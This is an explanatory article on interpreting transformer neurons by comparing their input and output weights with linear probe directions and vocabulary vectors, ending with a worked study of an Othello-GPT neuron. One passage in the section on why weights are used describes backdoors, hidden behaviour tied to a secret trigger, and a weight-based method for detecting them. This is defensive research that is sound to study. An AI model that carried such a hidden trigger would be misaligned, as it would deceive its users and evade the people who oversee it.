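# Reading a neuron's meaning from its input and output weights with probe directions

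## Neurons, the residual stream and linear probes

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers to produce a score for every possible next token. The network's learned knowledge is stored in its weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what computation those weights perform.

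About two thirds of a typical transformer's weights belong to its neurons. Each neuron has a set of input weights and a set of output weights, and a person cannot tell what either set means by looking at the numbers. To interpret them with the method described here, a researcher picks a property that a person can name, such as "this text is in French", and trains a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to recognise it from the model's internal state. The probe gives a direction that represents the property, and the researcher measures how closely each neuron's weights align with that direction. When the method works, it shows what a neuron responds to and what it adds to the internal state.

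### The residual stream

A transformer keeps one vector at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector the model looks up for that token. Every layer adds its output to the stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs. Attention layers move information between token positions. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which contain the neurons, process each position separately.

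A layer takes its input from the residual stream by multiplying the stream by a matrix. It then multiplies its internal activations by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. Researchers call these two steps reading and writing. Both are linear, apart from a rescaling called layer normalisation. The stream does no processing of its own, and whatever one layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative.

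The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. If someone rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave exactly as before. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having no privileged basis. Researchers therefore can't interpret it one coordinate at a time and have to find meaningful directions some other way. Neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which makes the single neuron a natural thing to study.

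The residual stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

### One neuron as a formula

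The dot product of two vectors, u · v, multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, −1 if they are opposite. With that, a plain neuron takes two lines:

a = f(w_in · x + b)

x → x + a · w_out

Here x is the residual stream at one token position, w_in is the vector of the neuron's input weights, with as many entries as the stream, and b is the bias, a single number. The function f is the nonlinearity. The simplest choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0; many language models use GELU, a smoother variant. The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The neuron multiplies its output weights, w_out, by a and adds the product to the stream.

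An MLP layer consists of thousands of such neurons in parallel. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the layer with two matrices. Each row of the first matrix is one neuron's w_in, and the matching column of the second is its w_out. Many recent models instead use gated neurons, which have two input vectors.

The input weights and bias determine when a neuron is active, and the output weights determine what it then does. The activation only scales w_out, so the neuron pushes the residual stream along the same line whatever the text. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) note in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that an ungated neuron detects only one direction, that of w_in. Components of the input orthogonal to w_in don't affect its activation.

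### Features as directions

A feature, in this literature, is roughly a property of the input that a person could recognise. No definition has won general agreement. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the features present simply add up. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths s₁, s₂, …, and their directions are d₁, d₂, …, the stream is

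x = s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + …

The features themselves may be complicated functions of the text. Only the last step, from features to vector, has to be linear. Putting this sum into the neuron's formula gives

w_in · x = s₁(w_in · d₁) + s₂(w_in · d₂) + …

Each feature contributes its strength times a fixed number to the neuron's input. That number is the dot product of the neuron's input weights with the feature's direction. The feature excites the neuron if the number is positive, inhibits it if the number is negative, and has no effect on it if the number is zero. The method relies on these numbers, which a researcher who knows the directions can compute without running the model.

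Real models often seem to work this way. The idea that they do is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which models represent all features as directions, from a weak one, on which they represent some that way. Their list of linearly represented features includes film-review sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, grammatical gender and truthfulness. They also list counterexamples to the strong version. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle, which requires a plane rather than a single direction. In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, researchers found a linear representation for relations whose two terms often occur together in text, such as country and capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as company and chief executive.

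Reading a neuron for a given feature requires only that the weak version hold for that feature, but explaining everything the neuron responds to would require something close to the strong version.

### How a probe supplies a direction

The directions are not labelled, so researchers have to learn them from examples. The usual tool is the linear probe, which goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). They froze a trained image classifier, took its activations h at some layer, and fitted a probe of the form softmax(Wh + b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities. In ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block they measured.

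To train a linear probe for a yes-or-no feature, a researcher runs many labelled texts through the language model and saves the residual stream at one layer. The probe assigns each saved vector x the probability σ(w · x + c), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. Training adjusts w and c to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that ridge regression is a common alternative.

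The vector w has the same number of entries as the stream, so it defines a direction in the stream. Moving x along w raises the probe's score fastest, and moving x at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. The length of w only affects how confident the probe is, so researchers commonly rescale w to length 1 before using it, as in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026).

The derivation above requires the encoding direction, the direction in which the stream moves when the feature is present, but training produces the probe direction, which is whatever best separates the examples. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) explicitly assumes that the weights of a well-trained classifier line up with the encoding direction if the directions of different features interfere very little. Another way to get a direction is to subtract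 the average stream of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that this difference depends only on the centres of the two groups, while a logistic probe uses every example and may separate them better. However, a direction that separates the examples better may not be closer to the encoding direction.

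The choice of examples matters at least as much. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for politicians. The probe may pick up a feature for politics in general if the negative examples are names of other people, or a feature for people if they are random words, and it could score well in either case. Features that happen to occur together in the training data can contaminate a direction in the same way. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) raises this problem for steering, the practice of adding directions to the stream to change a model's output.

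High accuracy also doesn't mean that a probe's direction is uniquely determined. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared probes for the same target across random seeds in networks that solve puzzles. On Sudoku, the probes' weight vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.71. On mazes, at the stage reported, only four kinds of target gave stable directions, with cosine similarities from 0.47 to 0.79.

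Even a perfect probe shows only that a feature is present in the residual stream at some layer. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) stress in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that it does not show which parts of the model put the feature there, or how the feature relates to the model's later output. The neurons' weights offer one way to find out.

### Reading the weights

The simplest form of the method takes a few lines of code. Neel Nanda described it in 2023 in the blog post *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, under the heading "Reading Off Neuron Weights". It compares a neuron's weights with a set of unit-length probe directions. The cosine between w_in and each direction shows what the neuron detects, and the cosine between w_out and each direction shows what it writes.

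As a toy example, suppose the stream has three dimensions and three features lie along its axes, with directions d₁ = (1, 0, 0), d₂ = (0, 1, 0) and d₃ = (0, 0, 1). A neuron has input weights w_in = (3, −4, 0), output weights w_out = (0, 0, 2), a ReLU nonlinearity, and no bias or normalisation.

The length of w_in is √(9 + 16) = 5. Its cosines with the three directions are therefore 3/5 = 0.6, −4/5 = −0.8 and 0. The output weights have cosines 0, 0 and 1. From these six numbers a researcher would guess that the first feature excites the neuron, the second suppresses it, and the neuron writes the third. Running a few inputs through the formula bears this out:

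| Stream x | w_in · x | Activation | Added to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 6 | 6 | (0, 0, 12) |
| (2, 2, 0) | −2 | 0 | nothing |
| (0, 2, 0) | −8 | 0 | nothing |
| (3, 2, 0) | 1 | 1 | (0, 0, 2) |

The first three rows fit the rule "if the first feature is present and the second is not, write the third". In the last row, both features are present, so under the rule the neuron should be inactive, but it is weakly active because its actual condition is 3s₁ > 4s₂. The rule is exact only when each feature is either absent or present at one standard strength.

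The cosines also don't depend on the length of w_in or on the bias, so someone who looked only at them would describe neurons that behave differently in the same way. A neuron with w_in = (30, −40, 0) has the same cosines but ten times the activation. With b = −7, the original neuron would be inactive on (2, 0, 0). With b = 3, it would be active on (2, 2, 0) and even on an input with no features.

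### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

The toy had as many dimensions as features. Real models probably have far more features than dimensions, and storing them in overlapping directions is called superposition. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This does little harm if most features are absent most of the time. In one of the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained for their 2022 paper, five features shared two dimensions as the corners of a pentagon once each feature was absent 90% of the time.

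A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. People often confuse the two. A model with more dimensions than features could still have polysemantic neurons, for instance if its features were perpendicular to one another but did not line up with single neurons.

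Both cause problems when reading weights with a limited set of probes. If the toy model also stored a fourth feature along (0.6, −0.8, 0), the same direction as w_in, and nobody had trained a probe for it, that feature would produce an activation of 10 at strength 2, against 6 for the first feature at the same strength. The six cosines would still be correct, and "first and not second" would still describe how the neuron responds to those two features, but the description would leave out the feature that activates the neuron most strongly.

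### Why use weights at all

The obvious alternative to reading a neuron's weights is to run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages on which the neuron is most active, but the results depend on the text. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) list dependence on a dataset as one of the main weaknesses of automated labelling, in which a second language model describes a unit from its most active examples. Weights are the same for every input. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) calls its approach "zero-pass" because it interprets the parameters without running the model on any text.

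The advantage is clearest for behaviour that ordinary text never sets off, such as a backdoor, which is a hidden response that someone has trained into a model and tied to a secret trigger. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) argue in *Weight Oracles* that methods based on activations need a run on specific inputs, so they can miss any behaviour those inputs don't trigger. They instead trained a language model to answer questions about another network's raw weights. Its training included no backdoors, yet it caught 94% of one type while wrongly flagging 20% of clean networks. The networks had only about 2,000 parameters each.

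Using probe directions gives up part of this advantage. Comparing a neuron's weights with a direction requires no data, but training the probe does, and any bias in the labelled examples affects every cosine computed with that probe. However, the data only have to cover the feature, not every situation in which some neuron might become active.

Weights alone can also mislead. Golimblevskaia and colleagues warn of this for units whose behaviour depends on context, and their method runs the model to check each trigger inferred from the weights. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) show why such a check is useful. They trained probes for race and ethnicity in three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, ranked the neurons of the last four MLP layers by the cosine of their output weights with each probe direction, and then measured the selected neurons' activations on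 text about each group. Neurons selected for the Latino direction were clearly active on text about Latino people in two of the models, with average activations of 0.83 and 0.71. Those selected for the Asian and Native American directions were much less selective, and in several models their average activation on text about their own group was close to zero or negative. The ranking used only output weights, which determine what a neuron writes when it is active but not which inputs activate it.

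## Reading neurons against the vocabulary, 2021 to 2022

Every language model contains one set of directions with known meanings. For each token t in its vocabulary, the list of all tokens it can produce, the model stores a vector u_t with as many entries as the residual stream. These vectors form the unembedding matrix. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with each u_t to get one score per token, called a logit, and passes the logits to the final softmax. Researchers compared neurons with the unembedding vectors before they compared them with probe directions, because using the unembedding requires no extra training or labelled examples.

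### Keys and values

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, which appeared at a conference in 2021, described an MLP layer as a kind of memory. An older design, the neural memory, stores pairs of vectors called keys and values. It compares the input with every key, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted sum of the values. Without its biases, an MLP layer computes nearly the same thing:

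MLP(x) = f(k₁ · x) v₁ + f(k₂ · x) v₂ + …

The only difference is that the weights don't have to add up to 1. Each neuron is one key-value pair. Its key k is the vector of input weights, w_in, and its value v is the vector of output weights, w_out.

Their test model had 16 layers, 247 million parameters and 65,536 neurons, and was trained on Wikipedia text. They interpreted the keys using training text rather than token vectors. They picked ten neurons per layer, computed each neuron's activation on every sentence prefix in the training data, and gave the 25 prefixes with the highest activation to graduate students, who looked for patterns shared by at least three prefixes. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9 the patterns were mostly superficial. One neuron in layer 1, for example, was most active on text ending in the word "substitutes".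 In higher layers the patterns were more often about meaning, and one neuron in layer 16 responded to text about television shows.

Geva and colleagues compared the values with the vocabulary by taking the dot product of each neuron's w_out with every token vector and noting the top-ranked token. They then checked whether this token came next in the text that activated the neuron most. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from a random guess among about 270,000 tokens, though the top token was still wrong for most neurons. Some neurons matched far more often. One in layer 15 had "part" as its top token, and "part" was the next word in 92% of the 50 texts that activated it most, such as "owing in large part".

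Geva and colleagues acknowledged that it was naive to assume that all layers use the same space as the unembedding, and suggested that this assumption could explain the poor results in the lower layers.

### Groups of related tokens

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) tested whether a neuron's top tokens have something in common, a less strict test than predicting the exact next word. They used the same Wikipedia model and the 12-layer GPT-2, again with ten random neurons per layer. Graduate students read the top 30 tokens for each neuron's output weights and marked any pattern that covered at least four of the tokens. For comparison, they did the same for random vectors with matching mean and spread, and for the summed output of whole MLP layers.

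| Share of top tokens that fit a concept | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons' output weights | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Whole-layer outputs | 19.7% | 11.8% |

(The figures leave out patterns that consisted only of punctuation or very common words.)

One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers" and "sushi". The random vectors are an important control because every vector has 30 top tokens, and people are good at finding patterns in lists of words. In GPT-2 the gap was clearer for concepts related to meaning, which covered 24.9% of the neurons' top tokens, compared with 4% of the random vectors'. The last row shows that the sum of all the neurons in a layer is less readable than the individual neurons.

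Unlike the next-word matches, these concepts appeared in every layer. However, a list of related words for an early neuron doesn't show that it makes those words more likely in the model's final output. There was more direct evidence for ten neurons that promoted words like "safe" and "thank". When Geva and colleagues held them at a high activation, the share of toxic continuations on a set of difficult prompts fell from 58.5% to 30.8%.

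### The direct push on a logit

The case for reading output weights this way is mostly algebra. The final residual stream is a sum that includes a · w_out from each neuron. Leaving aside normalisation, the logit of token t is the dot product of that sum with u_t, so it splits into one term per contribution:

logit of t = (embedding · u_t) + … + a (w_out · u_t) + …

The neuron adds its activation times w_out · u_t to the logit of token t. Splitting a logit into terms like this is called direct logit attribution. Only the activation depends on the text, so the order of tokens from most raised to most lowered is the same whenever the activation is positive. GELU also allows small negative activations, which reverse the order. In GPT-2, some of these produced contributions that were among the ten largest in their layer.

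Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the amounts a neuron adds to them multiply the odds between tokens. Suppose a neuron has activation 2, and its output weights have dot products of 1.5 with the unembedding vector for "tea" and −0.5 with the one for "car". The neuron adds 3 to the logit of "tea" and subtracts 1 from that of "car", so the odds of "tea" over "car" rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. Adding 3 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

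Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before the unembedding, complicates this a little. It subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and multiplies each entry by a learned number. On any given text, the division scales every neuron's contribution by the same factor, so it doesn't affect the ranking of tokens. The other two steps can change the ranking, but they are the same for every text, so a researcher can build them into the token vectors beforehand. Geva and colleagues skipped normalisation, then compared the top-30 token lists with and without it. The average overlap was 64.5% (shared tokens divided by all tokens on either list), or roughly 23 or 24 shared tokens out of 30.

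None of this depends on how the middle layers represent anything, so the output side is safer to read than the input side. But reading the output weights against the vocabulary covers only the neuron's direct effect on the logits, and a neuron can also affect them through later neurons. Suppose neuron A has activation 1, and its output weights have a dot product of 0.1 with "tea". If a later neuron B has input weights whose dot product with A's output weights is 5, then A raises B's activation by 5 (assuming B has a ReLU, no bias and no other input). If B's output weights have a dot product of 2 with "tea", A adds 0.1 to the "tea" logit directly and 10 through B. A list of A's top tokens would miss nearly all of its effect on that logit.

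A neuron can also affect predictions through attention. The direct term covers only the prediction at the neuron's own position in the text, but attention layers can carry the neuron's output to later positions. For example, a neuron that is active on the name of a city may have little effect on the next word but a large effect on an answer three sentences later. For neurons in the last MLP layer, the direct term captures nearly all of their effect because no layers follow. Neurons in earlier layers can have more effects that the term leaves out.

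### Reading input weights as tokens

In 2022 Dar, Geva and colleagues extended the idea to all of a transformer's weights in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, mainly using GPT-2 medium (24 layers). They reasoned that if the residual stream is roughly a mixture of token vectors, the dot product of w_in with each token vector shows which tokens excite the neuron.

Rewriting w_in · x exactly in terms of tokens requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. The standard choice is the pseudo-inverse, but it works poorly when researchers keep only the largest entries of each projection. In a test on random vectors that kept the top 1,000 entries, the pseudo-inverse gave results with a similarity of 0.10 to the true dot products, while the transposed embedding matrix gave 0.83. In practice, researchers therefore project input weights onto the vocabulary the same way as output weights.

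The evidence that this works was mixed. Input and output weights of the same neuron shared more top tokens than randomly paired ones from the same layer, and some pairs were clearly about one topic, such as months or organs of the body. But only about 5% of neurons had at least 15% overlap between their two lists of 100 tokens. When the researchers trained the last three layers of the smaller GPT-2 on film reviews, the changes in the input weights, but not those in the output weights, often projected onto words like "masterpiece" and "incompetence". So output weights aren't always easier to read than input weights.

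They also ran the comparison in reverse, averaging the embeddings of a few related tokens, such as "cm", "kg" and "inches", and ranking all neurons by the dot product of their weights with the average. This found neurons related to measurement. It is essentially the probe method, except that the direction comes from averaging token embeddings instead of training on examples.

The input side has no guarantee like the one for logits. A neuron reads the residual stream at its own layer, but the model applies the unembedding only at the end. Before then, training doesn't force the model to represent "this passage is about dogs" along the token vector for "dog", because any direction that later layers can use will work.

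There is some reason to expect a match near the first and last layers. Near the first layer, the stream still consists largely of token embeddings. Near the last, it has to be in a form suited to the unembedding. GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so the same token vectors can be used for both early and late layers, while a model with separate matrices would need its embedding vectors for the early layers. But the same vector probably means "the current token is 'dog'" in early layers and "the next token is likely to be 'dog'" in late ones.

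*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits a single neuron's weights into several vocabulary directions, and its choice of layers depends on whether the model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. For Gemma-2-2B, which does, it uses layers 4 and 18. For Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't, it uses only layers 18 and 22, because the residual stream aligns best with the unembedding in the middle-to-late layers.

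### Decoding a whole model in seconds

Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, applied the idea to input weights on a much larger scale. He took the linear input vector, one of the two input vectors of each gated neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and passed it through the model's output head (the unembedding) as if it were a final residual stream. Doing this for all 458,752 neurons took less than 8 seconds on one graphics card. To find a neuron for a given word, he looked for neurons for which that word had an unusually high probability relative to the 100 most likely tokens.

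The search for "dog" found a neuron in layer 26 that also decoded to "puppy" and to words for dog in other languages. The search for "California" found a neuron in layer 32, the last layer, that also decoded to "Sacramento" and "LA". Both neurons are late in the network, where the method is best justified.

Davies then clamped these neurons, fixing their values by hand. With the prompt "My favourite animal is", strongly negative values of the dog neuron brought the probability of "dog" to zero, and strongly positive ones raised it above 0.9. In the version of the model trained as an assistant, clamping the neuron at 145 made the model talk about dogs every time Davies asked for its favourite animal. The California neuron, by contrast, had to be strongly negative to bring the probability of "California" close to 1 after "I live in".

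These effects are real, but they come from what the neurons write. Davies had decoded input weights, which are supposed to show when a neuron becomes active. Clamping overrides the neuron's normal activation, so it doesn't test that decoding. A direct test would have measured the dog neuron's activation on texts about dogs and on other texts. The California result also shows why input weights alone don't determine whether a neuron promotes or suppresses a word, since the sign of the effect also depends on the output weights and on the other input vector, the gate.

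The top token was the same in the original model and the assistant version for 75.4% of neurons. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but wrong labels would be stable too if the extra training barely changed the weights. Davies also tested only a handful of neurons, which he had selected for their high scores, so it's hard to tell how many of the other labels are right.

He also reports some failures. A search for "Dumbledore" led to a more general neuron for wizards, and clamping it made the model name wizards, but never Dumbledore, as its favourite character. Sherlock Holmes did have his own neuron. Concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "social security", are also a problem, because the output head has no single vector for them.

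### Features without a token

Many things a model might represent have no single token, and multi-token phrases are a mild case of this problem. A model trained on records of a board game has tokens for the moves, but none for "the opponent holds this square". A date may be spread over several tokens, and the property "this event happened before 1900" has no token at all. A neuron could detect or write any of these, but its top tokens would still be a list of 30 words or fragments.

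In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) studied five models that solve mathematical problems by writing out long chains of reasoning. They counted a step as important if the model could no longer reach the right answer without it. On one set of problems, linear probes that read all of a model's layers together told important steps from removable ones with 75% to 80% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

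The researchers then projected each layer's probe weights onto the vocabulary. For every model, the top tokens were meaningless. One layer's list began with "qat", "eness" and "/modal", and another consisted partly of three-digit numbers. Importance could still be related to the token vectors, since a probe direction can differ from the encoding direction. But linear probes could find the feature, and the top tokens didn't indicate what it was. To look for neurons that detect or write such a feature, a researcher needs a direction from outside the vocabulary, such as one from a probe.

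## A board-game model and its probe, 2023

In 2023 Neel Nanda trained linear probes on a small transformer that predicts Othello moves. The probes were for the state of each board square, a kind of feature that has no token, and he then used them to interpret the model's neurons. The main results in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* took about 20 hours of work, and many are single cases. But a neuron's apparent meaning is unusually easy to check in a board game, because a short program can work out the true board after any sequence of moves.

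### Othello and Othello-GPT

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of an 8×8 board, two black and two white. The players take turns to place a disc, and every move must capture at least one of the opponent's. A move captures every unbroken line of opposing discs between the new disc and another disc of the same colour, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The captured discs flip to the mover's colour. One move can change squares on the far side of the board, and a disc can flip many times in a game, but a filled square stays filled.

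Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has a residual stream of 512 dimensions and 2,048 neurons in each layer. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token, and the model predicts the next token in a game. It never receives the rules or a picture of the board. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29% to 0.01%. Memorisation can't explain this, because a version trained without any games beginning with C4, one of the four possible first moves, still had an error rate of 0.02%.

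Random play involves no strategy, so the model only has to compute which moves are legal. The obvious way is to track the board. A person would update it after each move, but a transformer with eight layers can't make 30 updates in sequence. It has to compute the colour of every square from all the earlier moves within a few layers.

### "Mine" and "theirs"

Li and colleagues trained probes on the residual stream to classify each board square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate above 20% at every layer, only a little better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer brought the error down to 1.7%. This suggested that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form, in which case there would be no probe directions to compare with neurons' weights.

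They also showed that the model uses this information. They adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different colour for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. On boards that no legal game can reach, the model averaged 0.18 errors per position (illegal moves predicted plus legal moves missed), against 1.76 without the adjustment.

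Nanda found the linear form by looking at neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One was L5N1393, neuron 1393 in layer 5 (he numbers the layers 0 to 7). On odd moves it responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2, and on even moves to the same discs with the colours swapped. Black plays the odd moves and white the even ones, so in both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. Othello-GPT predicts both players' moves, and the same rules apply to both, so "mine" and "theirs" are more useful to it than "black" and "white".

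A little algebra shows why the first linear probes failed. Suppose the stream contains +d when the player to move owns a square and −d when the opponent does. A black disc then contributes +d on black's turns and −d on white's, and a white disc does the reverse. Over a whole game these contributions roughly cancel for each color, so no single direction separates black from white. On black's turns alone, d separates them perfectly. Nanda trained a linear probe on one player's turns and got almost perfect accuracy. With its labels swapped, the probe also worked fairly well on the other player's turns. He suspects that the nonlinear probe had combined linear features for whose turn it was and who owned the square.

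Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the new labels more thoroughly in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for mine, theirs and empty reached 99% accuracy by layer 4 and 99.6% at their best. Linear probes for black, white and empty never got above 75%, and the best nonlinear probe reached 98.7%. To change a square's colour in the model, they added a multiple of the matching probe direction to the residual stream at each layer. Over 1,000 test positions, this left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear method and 2.72 with no change. The model's later layers therefore respond to these directions, which high probe accuracy alone wouldn't have shown.

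The intervention doesn't prove that a probe direction is the same as the encoding direction. Nanda notes that a probe with a cosine of 0.7 to the true direction might work perfectly well. Some evidence suggests the two are close. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe after layer 5 with 99.4% accuracy, removed its directions from the stream, and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, which is chance for three classes. If the probe and encoding directions had been far apart, part of the encoding direction would have survived the removal, and the new probe could have used it.

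Nanda and colleagues trained another linear probe for whether the latest move had flipped a square, and it also worked well, so the model represents more than the board linearly. The board doesn't explain all of the model's predictions. From about move 30 onwards, the model sometimes had the right set of legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes could recover the whole board. Most blank squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler rule may be enough. But changing the board directions still changed the predictions in these positions, which suggests that the model uses both the board and a simpler rule.

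### Two directions per square

Nanda trained his own probes on the residual stream after layer 6, using four million games. He left out the first and last five moves, where the model behaves less regularly, and trained separate probes for black's and white's turns. He used only the probe for black's turns to read neurons, so "mine" means black.

The probe has three vectors for each square, w_blank, w_mine and w_theirs. Their dot products with the stream x are the three scores that go into the softmax. As with logits, only the differences between the scores matter, so two directions are enough:

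colour = w_mine − w_theirs

blank = w_blank − ½ w_mine − ½ w_theirs

The dot product of x with the colour direction is the probe's log odds that the square is mine rather than theirs. The dot product with the blank direction is the average of the log odds of blank over mine and of blank over theirs. Nanda describes this choice of blank direction as not very principled, though it worked. One could instead train a separate probe that only distinguishes blank squares from filled ones.

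He then rescaled every direction to length 1. There are 124 directions, 64 for colour and 60 for blankness, because the four centre squares are never blank. A neuron's cosines with these directions can be shown on two small pictures of the board, one for colour and one for blankness, with each square shaded according to its cosine. Researchers can often see at a glance which squares a neuron depends on.

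### Reading neuron L5N1393

Nanda labels the rows of the board A to H from the top and the columns 0 to 7 from the left. The input weights of L5N1393 stood out on three squares of one diagonal. They had a positive cosine with the blank direction for C0, a negative one with the colour direction for D1, and a positive one with the colour direction for E2. Together these describe the following pattern:

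| | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | blank | | |
| D | | theirs | |
| E | | | mine |

In this position C0 is a legal move because a disc there would enclose the opponent's disc on D1. The neuron seems to detect only this way of making C0 legal. In other positions, a disc on C0 could capture two, three or four discs on the same diagonal, or capture discs along the row, the column or the other diagonal. If the model uses separate neurons for many of these cases, it needs a lot of them.

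The neuron's input is a sum, and the bias and the nonlinearity turn it into an "and" of the three conditions. Suppose each condition adds 1 to w_in · x when it holds, a disc of the wrong colour on D1 or E2 subtracts 1, and a blank there adds nothing. With a bias of −2 and a ReLU, the activation is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. With a bias of −1, the cosines would be the same, but the neuron would also be active when only two of the conditions held and the third square added nothing.

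Nanda also measured how much of the neuron's input weights the probe directions account for. If P projects a vector onto the space that those directions span, the explained fraction is

‖P w_in‖² / ‖w_in‖²

The probe directions account for 64% of the squared length of L5N1393's input weights, compared with about 24% for a random vector. So most of what the neuron reads is about the board, but more than a third of the squared length lies in directions the probe doesn't cover, which could contain other features that excite or suppress the neuron. Nanda also warns that the probe directions aren't perpendicular to one another, so the individual cosines may partly count the same information twice.

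He had picked this neuron for its effect on the model's output, before he had a probe, and he never meant it to be typical. The pattern still became a standard example. Singh and colleagues use it to introduce their own search, and they found that short rules about the board give a good description of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

### Checking the reading against activations

The simplest check is to look at the positions where a neuron is most active. Nanda ran the model on 50 games, about 3,000 moves, and averaged the boards from the 1% of positions with the highest activation for L5N1393. In those positions, D1 was always "theirs" and E2 was always "mine". This result agrees with the weights and doesn't involve the probe. The evidence is not fully independent, because the same neuron had already suggested the labels "mine" and "theirs", but the probe's training didn't depend on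 the neuron. A bigger limitation is that the top 1% of positions don't show what the neuron does in the other 99%, where it might respond to something else.

The dot products of the neuron's output weights with the unembedding vectors show that it strongly raises the logit of C0, as expected, but also slightly raises that of D1, which can't be a legal move because it is occupied whenever the pattern is present. Nanda left this unexplained. The unembedding vectors for neighbouring squares may overlap, so that pushing the residual stream towards C0 also pushes it a little towards D1. The error would do no harm if other neurons lowered D1's logit by more.

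Nanda had noticed L5N1393 through activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. He took the first 30 moves of a game and changed the last one, which made C0 an illegal move instead of a legal one. He ran the model on the changed game but gave L5N1393 its activation from the original. This restored 75% of the difference in C0's logit, much more than the neuron's direct effect on the logit could account for, so most of its influence passed through later layers. Copying single neurons' activations in the opposite direction, from the changed game into the original, did little damage. The model has backups, possibly because it was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

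These results show that the neuron matters for C0, but they don't show whether it is active whenever the pattern occurs. To test this, Nanda used what he calls a spectrum plot. He collected the neuron's activations on many positions, split the positions by whether they contained the full pattern, and drew a histogram of the activations for each group. If the neuron detected exactly this pattern, the two histograms would hardly overlap.

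Almost all the high activations came from positions with the pattern. However, at many positions with the pattern, the neuron was practically off, with the small negative activations that GELU allows. A high activation must therefore require some further condition that wasn't apparent from the input cosines. It could lie in the 36% of the input weights outside the probe's space, or in smaller cosines with other squares that are easy to overlook in a picture. Nanda suggested looking at the positions with the pattern where the activation was highest and lowest, refining the description, and then ablating the neuron to see whether the model's predictions changed as the description implied.

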